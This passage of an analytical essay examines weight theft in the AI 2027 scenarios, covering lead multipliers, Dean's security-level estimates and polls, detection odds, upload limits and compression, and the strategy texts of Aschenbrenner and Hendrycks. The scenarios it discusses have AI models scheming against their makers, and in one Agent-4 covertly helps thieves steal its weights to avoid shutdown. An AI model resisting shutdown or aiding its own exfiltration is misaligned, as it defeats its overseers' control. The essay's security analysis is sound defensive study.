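In August, DeepCent is still only two months behind, compared with six months before the theft. If the lag had stayed at six months, DeepCent would just have been reaching Agent-2's level on its own, with a multiplier of about 3 instead of 10. In AI 2027, the theft therefore gains China at least four months at a time when a few months matter enormously.

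But each month of lag represents much more research in August 2027 than it did in 2026. When OpenBrain's multiplier was around 1.5, a six-month lead equaled about nine months of ordinary algorithmic research. Its multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so its two-month lead now equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. DeepCent's models have therefore fallen further behind in capability, even though the lag is fewer months. The theft kept DeepCent competitive, but judging by the multipliers, it would probably have needed another theft, or many more chips, to catch up.

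China also loses most of its spies. The US government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and by May only one spy remains, who is not a Chinese national. This person passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the Americans start wiretapping employees and catch the spy in August. From then on, DeepCent has to train its own models. In Beijing, the doves now suggest trying to steal the weights again, while the hawks want to act against Taiwan.

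### How the shorter lead affects American decisions

The theft may matter most because it makes OpenBrain less willing to pause. In September 2027, the company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4, its newest model, is secretly working against the company. The team wants to shut it off until they understand what is happening. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is "just two months behind", so a pause could hand the lead to China.

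Opponents of a pause repeat this argument in October before a committee of company and government representatives. *AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on whether the committee votes 6–4 for or against a pause.

In one ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain spends October training a safer but less capable model, and by December DeepCent has closed the two-month gap. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have done the same work and stayed ahead. AI 2027 has no version without the theft, so we can only guess whether a longer lead would have changed any votes. But opponents of a pause clearly had a better argument with a lead of two months than they would have had with six.

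In the other ending, the committee votes to carry on. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, who now fears both American power and the AI systems, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the United States shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees. The theft has brought DeepCent close enough that the Americans are afraid to pause alone, but they are still far enough ahead that they don't want a treaty.

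Neither ending is good for the leaders who ordered the theft. If OpenBrain carries on, American and Chinese AI systems conspire against their makers and kill almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down, DeepCent's next model betrays the Chinese government in a secret bargain with its American counterpart, and the Communist Party falls from power the same year. These outcomes follow mostly from AI 2027's assumptions about how hard advanced AI will be to control, and only indirectly from the theft. The planners in mid-2026 had considered whether they could get the weights and whether they would get a second chance, but the story gives no sign that they had considered how a frightened American government would behave with a shorter lead.

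## The polls and security estimates behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, China can steal Agent-2 because OpenBrain's defences are too weak to stop a determined state, and China faces retaliation because Washington finds out quickly. Dean explains both assumptions in *Security Forecast*, which combines personal estimates with two small polls. Dean published it in April 2025, so some of the estimates can now be checked.

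### How Dean measured weight security

RAND defines its security levels loosely, for example as defences that "can likely thwart" a class of attacker. Under Dean's more precise definition, a company reaches a weights security level (WSL) if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its frontier weights in under two months. For WSL4, the attackers are leading intelligence services running standard operations.

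This threshold is demanding enough that a company can fall short of a level and still stop most thefts. OpenBrain would be below WSL4 even if it could stop nine out of ten such operations. The scale also does not measure detection, so a theft that the company discovers an hour too late counts as a failure, just like one it never discovers.

Dean made a separate scale for algorithmic secrets because they are so much smaller. A company fails on that scale if more than one kilobyte leaks out of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month. Dean wrote that such a theft needs about a million times less bandwidth than stealing 2 terabytes of weights. (The ratio is actually two billion, which makes the argument stronger.)

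The table gives Dean's estimates for OpenBrain. "Employees with access" are people who can see more than a tenth of the company's most useful recent secrets, and "compromised" employees are those leaking these secrets to China, as spies or under coercion.

| Date | Size of weights | Copying rate a thief needs | WSL | Employees with access | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 or 2 TB | 0.5 TB a month | 2.2 | 1,000 | 5 |
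| December 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB a month | 2.7 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB a month | 3.3 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB a month | 3.8 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB a month | 4.3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB a month | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The file grows roughly in line with past trends until early 2027, then shrinks because automated research finds ways to get more out of smaller models. Dean's appendix gives two different sizes for December 2024. Some of the copying rates are also too low to meet the two-month deadline. At 2.5 terabytes a month, the 8-terabyte file of December 2026 would take more than three months to copy. The 2027 rates fit the deadline, and nothing else in the forecast seems to depend on the earlier rates.

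Dean put the leading American start-ups at WSL2 in December 2024 mainly because of the risk from insiders. About 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily work, so it was hard to defend against a disloyal employee. Dean thought an established company like Google might already be at WSL3.

The starting figure of five compromised employees is 0.5% of those with access, roughly the share of spies that Dean estimated among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. The share rises to 1% in 2026. By April 2027 the number of spies has fallen from 20 to 3, but only because OpenBrain gives fewer people access, and the share is still 1%. The spies in the table know secrets, but some may not be able to reach the weights, so the number who could help steal them may be smaller than the table suggests.

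### Two months or two hours

Dean's table gives theft rates in terabytes per month. The thieves in *AI 2027* copy roughly 3 terabytes in under two hours, a rate of about 1,100 terabytes per month, which is more than 200 times the highest rate in the table.

The definition of WSL covers fast thefts, since a theft that takes two hours also takes less than two months. The monthly rates are meant to be the slowest that would still get the whole file out in time. A company at WSL3 has to stop criminals whether they work quickly or slowly, and a company below WSL4 may fail to stop a state at either speed.

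The speed of the theft is harder to reconcile with the way companies are supposed to reach WSL3. According to Dean, the main challenge is restricting the high-bandwidth connections that leave data centres, and American companies would have a reason to do this in 2026. But in February 2027 the data centre in the story can still send out around 100 gigabytes a second, and OpenBrain shuts most of its external connections only after the theft. If OpenBrain had capped outgoing data at 5 terabytes a month, the thieves would have needed about 18 days to copy the file.

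Perhaps OpenBrain had restricted the connections that criminals could reach but left fast ones open for its own work, and China's thieves could reach those. Or it may have relied on software limits, which a capable state might be able to remove. In both cases, the two-hour theft depends on a gap in the restrictions that WSL3 is supposed to require. The size of the file matters much less. Dean's figures imply about 9 terabytes for February 2027, three times as much as in the story, but the thieves could transfer even that in two hours using little more than 1% of the connection's capacity.

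### The November 2024 poll

Dean used two polls from events organised by FAR.Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. The larger one took place on 16 November 2024, during a scenario-planning session at a workshop on AI security. Twenty-seven of the 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
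| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

Dean saw strong consensus in the answers about theft. With 27 answers, the usual 95% margin of error puts agreement between about 59% and 89%, a majority even at the low end. But that margin is valid only for a random sample, and the respondents had chosen to attend a Saturday workshop on AI security. They probably worry more about theft than most computer security specialists, and they may also know more about how AI companies work.

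The 78% is the share of participants who agreed, not the probability of a theft. A participant could agree whether they put the chance of a theft at 51% or were certain of it. A steady risk of 13% a year would add up to just over 50% by the end of 2029, so a participant could agree and still think a theft in 2027 was unlikely.

The statement also covers any state and any kind of theft, so a Russian operation that nobody discovered until 2035 would make it true. The poll therefore supports the idea that states can and will steal weights, but it doesn't measure whether they would go ahead if they expected the Americans to notice.

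### The January 2025 poll

The other poll did cover detection. Ten people took part in a forecasting session on Zoom on 23 January 2025. Dean gives the response rate as 90%, so perhaps only nine of them answered. The respondents estimated probabilities, and Dean adjusted some of the results to fit the scenario.

| Question | Poll | Dean's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals frontier weights from the US in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | It finds out within four weeks |
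| If it finds out that China stole an AI that scores 100% on Cybench, will it intervene urgently to bring security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | Reaching SL5 takes about 12 months |
| Will the Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, meet SL5 standards before 2028? | 41.5% | The leading US project reaches WSL5 around the end of 2027 |
| Will 200 top researchers in a US government project include at least one foreign spy or coerced person? | 51.0% | One remains in August 2027 |

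Cybench is a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and Stargate is OpenAI's programme to build very large data centres.

In this poll, the estimated chance that the government would promptly detect the theft was 47%. Dean adjusted the figure "up slightly" because the government would be watching AI companies more closely in a world where AI advanced as fast as in the scenario. This small adjustment matters because a story has to settle on one outcome, and moving the figure just above 50% makes detection the expected one. *AI 2027* goes much further than the poll, since an AI monitor notices the theft on the day it happens.

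With so few participants, one person could have changed the result. If 46.9% is a simple average of ten answers, one participant answering 90% instead of 10% would have raised it to 54.9%. Dean doesn't report how much the answers varied, so the participants may all have been unsure, or half may have expected quick detection while the other half thought it very unlikely.

The question also doesn't specify whether the month begins when the copying starts or when it ends. It is about detection by the American government, and a company might notice a theft weeks before it tells anyone in Washington. Detection would count even if the government didn't know which state was responsible, so the 46.9% doesn't cover attribution.

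More importantly, the question doesn't specify how hard the thieves try to hide. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team argued that most state attacks are never detected, because most entries on target lists in leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) records have never become public. This doesn't prove that nobody noticed the attacks, since victims and governments often keep quiet about what they find. But anyone who had such patient, secret operations in mind would have given a low answer.

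The 46.9% estimate averages over all kinds of theft. It should be higher for thieves who have decided to accept detection, because they copy faster and hide less. This is a better reason for raising it than the one Dean gives.

Chinese planners who took the poll at face value would see a slightly better than even chance that Washington would not learn of the theft for at least a month. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent needs about a month, with Agent-2's help, to get its mix of chips working efficiently. A state that is willing to be detected can therefore still have a fair chance of using the model for a while before anyone responds.

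The story also depends on several events that the participants considered slightly unlikely. If quick detection and SL5 at Stargate before 2028 were independent, the chance of both would be about 19%. They are probably not independent, because discovering a theft would push the government to improve security. The true figure should therefore be higher, but it could still be well below 50%.

The January poll also asked how much better at hacking American AI would have to be before sabotage could add a month to the American lead within three months, which bears on how severely the United States could retaliate. If China's AI could do hacking tasks that take a top human team one day, participants thought American AI would have to manage tasks that take about 23 days. Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time a team of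 five top professionals would need. By that measure, OpenBrain's AI leads DeepCent's by only 2.4 to 1 in April 2027 and 4 to 1 in August, but by 50 to 1 in December.

If the participants were right, American cyberattacks could do little to punish China for most of the year after the theft, which is what happens in *AI 2027*. The estimate doesn't cover sanctions or military strikes.

### The estimates compared with 2026

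AI has become good at hacking slightly sooner than Dean expected. Dean forecast that the best internal model would score 100% on Cybench by December 2026. In testimony published in June by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task. So the kind of AI that the January poll asked about now exists, and a state could try to steal it.

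Security is close to the forecast but probably slightly below it. Dean expected WSL3.3 for December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report of 4 December that the two companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, according to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quoted Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying that the companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

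Anthropic reasonably objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, since an outside assessor can miss defences as well as weaknesses. But the dispute is about whether Anthropic has fully reached SL3, which makes little difference to Chinese intelligence. The company largely agrees with its critics about whether it could stop a capable state. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states that use previously unknown software flaws are "out of scope", and Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them.

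Earlier estimates suggest that progress has been slow. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. *Security*, a May 2025 talk by Thiergart, who co-leads a group that works on SL5, put most of them at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart thought that a few had started on SL4 measures and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. These are informed guesses, since companies don't publish their levels, but they imply that companies gained at most about one level in nearly three years. Dean has OpenBrain gain 1.7 levels in 2027 alone, with the government's help and much better AI.

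Some of the delay comes from the companies' priorities. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Researchers told Gladstone that security at the leading companies had improved over the past year but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". A former OpenAI researcher said that one weakness went unfixed for months after someone reported it on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Gladstone also heard that attackers had stolen intellectual property in an attack on a major technology company's AI data centre, but Perrigo doesn't identify the company or the attackers.

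Anthropic has some defences that would make a two-hour theft difficult. The August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. OpenBrain seems to lack bandwidth limits in *AI 2027*. How much these limits would slow a thief depends on how low they are and whether every data centre has them. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of the report.

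The same report contains some evidence about how quickly a company notices intruders. In April 2026, contractors at outside firms used a flaw in a data-collection platform to access several models, including Mythos Preview. The model was within their reach for roughly two weeks (*D* in the earlier inequality), but Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it (*R*). The contractors could only use the model and never reached its weights, which Anthropic presumably watches more closely. In another case, AI agents running outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computer cluster, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Neither case involved spies, but both suggest that noticing a problem often takes longer than responding to it. The automatic alarm in *AI 2027* would be of little use if the thieves found an unmonitored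 part of the system.

Anthropic also expects states to become more interested in stealing weights. It has made distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, harder and tightened its checks on customers. As it becomes harder to get a model's abilities in these other ways, theft becomes relatively more attractive. AI companies have started recruiting people who know how state espionage works. In November 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring from the CIA.

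### When SL5 might arrive

Dean's forecast has OpenBrain at WSL5 in December 2027. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues released the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for the real equivalent in AI data centres. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. The web edition (2026) lists 43 controls and aims for security against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, later than Dean's date for OpenBrain.

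The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry when Thiergart described it in 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants American companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. This sounds like what most participants in the November poll considered impossible even with $100 billion, but the Task Force wants companies to do most of the work before they need it. A company that began only after a theft would be much closer to the situation in the poll.

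Thiergart gave several reasons why even a determined government would find a crash programme difficult. Many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, and security clearances take too long for the industry. Strictly separating information would make research much less productive, and few engineers want to move to a remote site next to a data centre. *AI 2027* assumes that the government gets past at least the clearance problem within a few months of the theft.

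Companies have little reason to accept such costs alone. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage against those that didn't. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, argued for a national effort instead. Anthropic has promised "moonshot R&D for security" against the best-resourced attackers by the time its models can greatly accelerate AI research. In August, the blogger Zvi judged in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had made only marginal progress on this and its other preparations. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep selling access to a model at SL5. If it couldn't, it would have to choose between protecting its best model from states and earning money from it.

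## After a detected theft: whether a second one would follow

In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's weights only once, taking Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain's security doesn't reach WSL5 until December, and in those ten months the company develops Agent-3 and Agent-4, which are much better models. The scenario therefore needs a reason why China doesn't steal weights again.

### Why the scenario has only one theft

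One critic of the scenario called it naive to assume that China could get the weights only once or twice. The critic argued that China already has insiders who know OpenBrain's infrastructure, and that it knows how the company develops its models. China might not even need the weights if it could use distillation instead.

A member of the team behind the scenario agreed that China could very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and said the decision whether to include a second theft was a toss-up. The team left it out for two reasons. OpenBrain, with help from the national-security agencies, could quickly and easily have made another theft harder and much slower. And because China was only two to three months behind through 2027, another stolen model would have helped it too little to justify the extra effort.

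The second argument looks weaker if one measures the lead in research progress instead of months. At OpenBrain's pace in the summer of 2027, a two-month lead equals at least 20 months of ordinary algorithmic research. The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* conclude in August that minor differences in AI capability now will mean critical gaps in military capability later. The doves among them propose another theft and are even willing to consider physically infiltrating a data centre.

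Even without another theft, China might learn more from the copy it already has. Banerjee pointed out that a stolen model may contain some of its developer's secrets, for example if the company trained it on internal documents or keeps training it while it works. The thief could then extract them by questioning the copy. Agent-2 never really stops training, so China's copy might contain such secrets. But DeepCent would still be short of chips to train a new model.

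### The upload limit

The first argument depends mainly on an upload limit. In *AI 2027*, American officials are satisfied by May 2027 that the weights are secure for the time being. The reason, given in a footnote, is that another theft like the first would now take more than three months. Agent-3 fills about 10 terabytes at full precision, and OpenBrain has closed many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, which slows its research only a little.

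To copy Agent-2's 3 terabytes in two hours, the thieves needed an average rate of

3,000,000 MB ÷ 7,200 s ≈ 420 MB per second.

If 10 terabytes take three months, or about 90 days, the average rate is

10,000,000 MB ÷ 7,776,000 s ≈ 1.3 MB per second.

This limit is about the speed of a slow home internet connection. Copying now takes 1,080 times as long as it did in February, mostly because the rate is lower, as the file is only about three times as large. If OpenBrain had set the same limit in February, Agent-2 would have taken 27 days to copy.

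A company can work with such a slow connection if it keeps the model for its own use. At 4.5 bytes per token, 1.3 megabytes a second is more than 280,000 tokens a second, far more than OpenBrain's staff could read. The hundreds of thousands of Agent-3 copies exchange most of their work inside the data centres, where the limit doesn't apply.

The limit takes away most of what a thief gains by accepting detection. In February, OpenBrain had only two hours to notice the theft and respond (*D* + *R* in the earlier inequality). With the limit, it could take a week to respond and still stop the theft before the copy was complete, as long as it noticed by day 83. If it noticed on day 30 and cut the connection on day 37, the thieves would have only 41% of the file. China could still ignore the risk of detection in the last week, but it would have to stay hidden for almost twelve weeks before that.

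In the footnote, China could still mount an OC5 operation despite the limit, and OpenBrain has no guarantee against one. But the Americans inspect the data centres thoroughly and put their own spies on high alert, and the intelligence agencies are confident they would at least learn of such an operation in advance. The agencies may be overconfident, since Chinese spies had worked inside OpenBrain for years and one of them is still there in May.

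A slow theft would also give China an outdated model. Suppose the thieves started copying Agent-3 in mid-May and finished in mid-August. They would still have the May version, which makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research between 5 and 10 times faster. By August, DeepCent's improved copy of Agent-2 already makes its own algorithmic research 10 times faster, so DeepCent would gain little or nothing from the theft.

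Stealing Agent-4 would be no better. It gives OpenBrain a multiplier of about 50 in September, but a theft that began then would end in December, when Dean forecasts that DeepCent will have a multiplier of 200 if neither side slows down. These comparisons are rough because a multiplier also depends on how many chips a company has. Still, they support the team's decision better than the argument about the size of the lag does. Stealing Agent-3 could have been worth a lot to China if it were quick, but not if it took three months.

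This conclusion depends on how fast AI improves. If progress were five times slower, copying the weights would still take three months, but in that time the model would fall only as far behind the frontier as it does in 18 days of *AI 2027*. A slow, secret theft would then make sense again, and several in a row might too.

### Smaller files and busier connections

A reviewer who commented on the scenario before its release now expects more than one theft, though a single theft remains plausible. The reviewer's best guess is that China would again have obtained what Agent-3 or Agent-4 learned through reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, and would probably have stolen the full weights again.

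The reviewer had become less optimistic about upload limits because companies were training smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and it seemed possible to compress models further, for example by distilling a large one into a small one. A thief who succeeds "once or twice" would also get one or two of the only three main models OpenBrain has before its security becomes really good in December.

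The copying time shrinks in proportion to the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple model to show how much this helps a thief. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, and the copying takes *T* days, then the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

With a 5% chance of detection each day, a 90-day theft of Agent-3 would have only a 1% chance of going undetected. Compressing the file to a tenth of its size would shorten the theft to nine days and raise that chance to 63%. The 5% and the tenfold compression are only illustrations. This calculation counts detection as failure, which is nearly right for a theft that takes months but wrong for one that takes two hours.

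In July 2027 OpenBrain itself releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, which is distilled from Agent-3, costs a tenth as much and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. If its weights file is also a tenth of the size, copying it at 1.3 megabytes a second would take nine days. A thief could probably copy it much faster, because the data centres that serve Agent-3-mini to the public have to send out far more text. *AI 2027* considers what terrorists could do with these weights, but not whether China would steal them. China could also become a customer and distil the model.

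The main difficulty with upload limits is that they can't be lower than the amount of data a company has to send its customers. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, while acknowledging that much of the information needed to judge the idea was available only to AI companies. Greenblatt thought the amount sent to customers might be acceptable because a model might generate no more tokens in total than it has parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Tokens and parameters each take up a few bytes at most, so in that case a limit just high enough for customers would let out only a few copies' worth of data over the model's whole life. Greenblatt called the ratio of total tokens to parameters the main source of uncertainty.

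For models that companies sell, the ratio now looks much worse. Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A thief who could use all of the permitted traffic would need only about a day to copy the model. A commenter on the post estimated that Google's models produced 100 trillion tokens of output in July 2025. That is more than 3 trillion a day, about the same as the number of parameters Elon Musk has given for Grok 4. The commenter estimated that one data centre's daily text and a model's weights are each between 1 and 10 terabytes.

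A day is still twelve times as long as the theft of Agent-2 took. As another commenter pointed out, if the stolen file took up the whole connection, every customer's request would fail, and somebody would notice. A thief who wants to avoid detection can use only the spare capacity. If a company allows 1 terabyte a day and its customers use 800 gigabytes, a 1-terabyte file would take five days. A thief who accepts detection could use the whole connection, but customers would soon complain, and the company would have most of a day to act.

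Rinberg and colleagues thought that upload limits were valuable because they turn a theft that is over before people can react into one that takes days or weeks. Defenders still need monitoring and a quick response, which would ideally slow any successful theft so much that the model is out of date when the last piece arrives.

A company can also compress its own text, as Greenblatt suggested, and lower the limit accordingly. A language model predicts the next word, and predictable words take very little data to send if the receiver can make the same predictions with the same model. Rinberg and colleagues tested this and some more radical methods. The last column of the table applies their results to a company that produces a terabyte of text a day and wants to protect a 1-terabyte model.

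| What the company sends | Share of the original data | Time to steal the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 100% | 1 day |
| Text compressed with a general language model | 18% | about 6 days |
| Text compressed with a model adapted to the subject | 10% | 10 days |
| Answers rewritten as briefly as possible, then compressed | 3% | about 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers that help a small model outside | 0.06–0.4% | 250 to 1,700 days |

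The results in the second and third rows come from real chatbot conversations, and those in the last two mostly from test problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so they may not carry over to everything customers ask for.

The last method resembles the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the protected system attempts a problem, then generates ten questions about its attempt for the large model to answer. The large model can reproduce the questions itself, so only the ten answers have to leave the system. The method closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier problems but only 7–38% on harder ones, and the researchers do not consider it ready for use. The methods that preserve the text exactly are much closer to practical use, but they gain only days.

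Thieves can compress the weights too. If they could shrink them to a tenth of their size, they would cancel the tenfold gain in the third row, and the theft would again take a day. Greenblatt's proposal assumed that text is easier to compress than weights. That is probably true if both have to arrive unchanged, but a thief may accept a slightly damaged copy.

An even smaller file may be enough for a thief who already has an earlier version. Companies can adapt a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Rinberg and colleagues put such an add-on at 10 to 200 megabytes, and even the largest would get past OpenBrain's limit in under three minutes. The improvements from Agent-2 to Agent-3 are surely too extensive to fit in a file that small, since Agent-3 thinks in a different way. But if companies came to improve their models mainly by further training the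 same base, a state that had stolen the base once could get the later improvements much more easily.

The upload limit in *AI 2027* therefore seems most credible for a large model that the company uses only internally. OpenBrain's most valuable models are of this kind, so the limit could plausibly have protected Agent-3 and Agent-4 for some months. It would have done much less to protect a model with millions of customers.

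### A second theft that nobody notices

China steals the weights twice in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind at the start of 2027. And Agent-4, which has developed its own goals, does not accept being switched off.

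The first theft is much the same as before. DeepCent is more than six months behind, China has spies in all the leading American companies, and early in 2027 China steals Agent-2. The theft is "not subtle", but it succeeds, and DeepCent starts turning the copy into its own model, Deep-1. In response, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three American companies and puts stricter requirements into their contracts, so security also improves at the two companies that weren't robbed. But the companies still care most about speed, because any that slowed down would lose to the other two.

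After another company's model causes four deaths in an accident, Congress also requires the companies to give their weights to the Department of Energy for national-security tests. The AI Futures Project doesn't discuss how this requirement affects theft, but the requirement creates another set of copies to protect.

In *AI 2027*, China's attempts to steal weights are "common" by September, so the first theft has not ruled out a second, as planners in the scenario had feared it would. In early October one of these attempts obtains a complete copy of Agent-4, and neither OpenBrain nor Washington finds out. Agent-4 had helped the thieves, without their knowledge, because it expected OpenBrain to shut it down.

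| | Theft of Agent-2 | Theft of Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Early 2027 | Early October 2027 |
| Does the victim notice? | Yes | No |
| Security measures in response | Government staff and stricter contracts at three companies | None |
| What Washington believes afterwards | China has Agent-2 | Only OpenBrain has Agent-4 |
| Effect on the race | China closes most of a six-month gap | China takes the lead by early November |

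The most important difference is what Washington believes. In late October, American officials have to decide what to do about Agent-4 after tests suggest that it is probably working against its makers. They worry that shutting it down could lose them the race to China, but the President orders OpenBrain to do it anyway. None of them knows that DeepCent has been using the same model for weeks. If they had known, they might have kept Agent-4 running out of fear, or pressed Beijing much harder for a joint pause. Secrecy spares China retaliation and new security measures, and it also lets the United States give up its best model without realising that China has a copy.

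The theft stays secret, but China can't hide its effects for long. In early November, American intelligence notices that DeepCent has a far better model than it had less than two months earlier. The President uses emergency powers to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris Labs in an attempt to catch up. Nobody punishes China, because nobody knows about the theft. China therefore has about a month before Washington notices a change, and it avoids blame for longer.

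China's leaders get limited direct use out of Agent-4, because DeepCent freezes its copies as a precaution after the American test results become public. DeepCent's own model, Deep-1, is almost as good by then. But Agent-4 and Deep-1 have already secretly joined forces against both governments, and the Chinese Communist Party eventually loses power. A state that steals a model may not benefit if being stolen serves the model's own goals.

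The hackers used an approach similar to the one that had got them caught in the spring, and were presumably prepared for OpenBrain to notice again. The theft was both fast and unnoticed only because they had help they didn't know about. The scenario shows how valuable an unnoticed theft can be, but a government could hardly plan for one like this.

The two scenarios disagree mainly about Agent-4's motives. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that an escape is possible but that the model would probably lose more than it gained, partly because people would eventually notice. Commenting on the newer scenario, Kokotajlo admitted that Agent-4's passive acceptance of its shutdown was a flaw in the earlier one, and thought that Agent-4 would realistically have found some way to resist.

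But the newer scenario also depends on weaker defences. Agent-4 first appears in September, and China has all of its weights by early October. An upload limit that stretched the copying over three months would have left the thieves with about a third of the file at most. The AI Futures Project doesn't mention such a limit, so OpenBrain may never have introduced one, perhaps because of competition from NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Or it may have relied on a software limit, which a model involved in the company's cybersecurity could have changed. A physical limit on the connection would have slowed the theft even with inside help.

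## Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy: stealing or sabotaging

In *AI 2027*, China falls behind and responds by stealing the model of the leading company, OpenBrain. It could instead have sabotaged OpenBrain's data centres, so that neither country had the model. Two influential strategy texts stress different responses by a state that fears losing the race. *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, mostly warns of theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, mostly predicts sabotage. Neither text examines a theft whose planners expect the victim to notice.

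### Aschenbrenner on theft just before automated research

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter "Lock Down the Labs", Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China, and that weights become worth stealing when the model can do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner most feared a theft "on the cusp of an intelligence explosion", a period in which AI automates AI research and therefore improves very quickly. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the stolen model to automate its own AI research, and the American lead would disappear.

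The best time to steal weights would be after models can do research but before the leader is far ahead. Aschenbrenner thought that a few months' lead on superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything) could bring a decisive military advantage, so this window might last only a few months. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* falls roughly within it, since the model greatly speeds up research but still needs people to direct it.

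Aschenbrenner expected China to commit billions of dollars, thousands of employees and even special operations teams to getting into American AI projects once its leaders understood the stakes. This is more than RAND allowed even for an OC5 attacker, but RAND's figures describe a single operation, while Aschenbrenner meant China's whole effort. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme, if this were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

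In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders had probably not yet grasped how important AI would become. American security therefore had to improve faster than China's efforts grew, but it didn't have to withstand the largest possible operation immediately.

The chapter is much less clear about detection. Aschenbrenner wrote that intelligence agencies would "pay any cost" to get into the companies, which could include exposure, and nobody could hide a raid by special forces for long. But most of the chapter's examples are secret operations. In one, a Google employee took AI code and, by Aschenbrenner's account, got caught only after doing conspicuous things such as starting prominent companies in China. Aschenbrenner didn't discuss whether an alarm could interrupt a theft of weights, or how the United States would punish such a theft.

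Aschenbrenner also expected sabotage, but later in the race. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that China might make "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects if it were clearly losing. He explained in a footnote that once a country has used superintelligence to build something like an impenetrable missile defence, its rivals can no longer stop it, so they have a strong incentive to disable its computers before then. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once China was clearly losing, partly to avoid such an attack.

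These two fears fit together, although Aschenbrenner didn't connect them. China would steal weights while a copy could still let it catch up, and turn to sabotage when a copy was no longer enough or it could no longer get one.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable a rival

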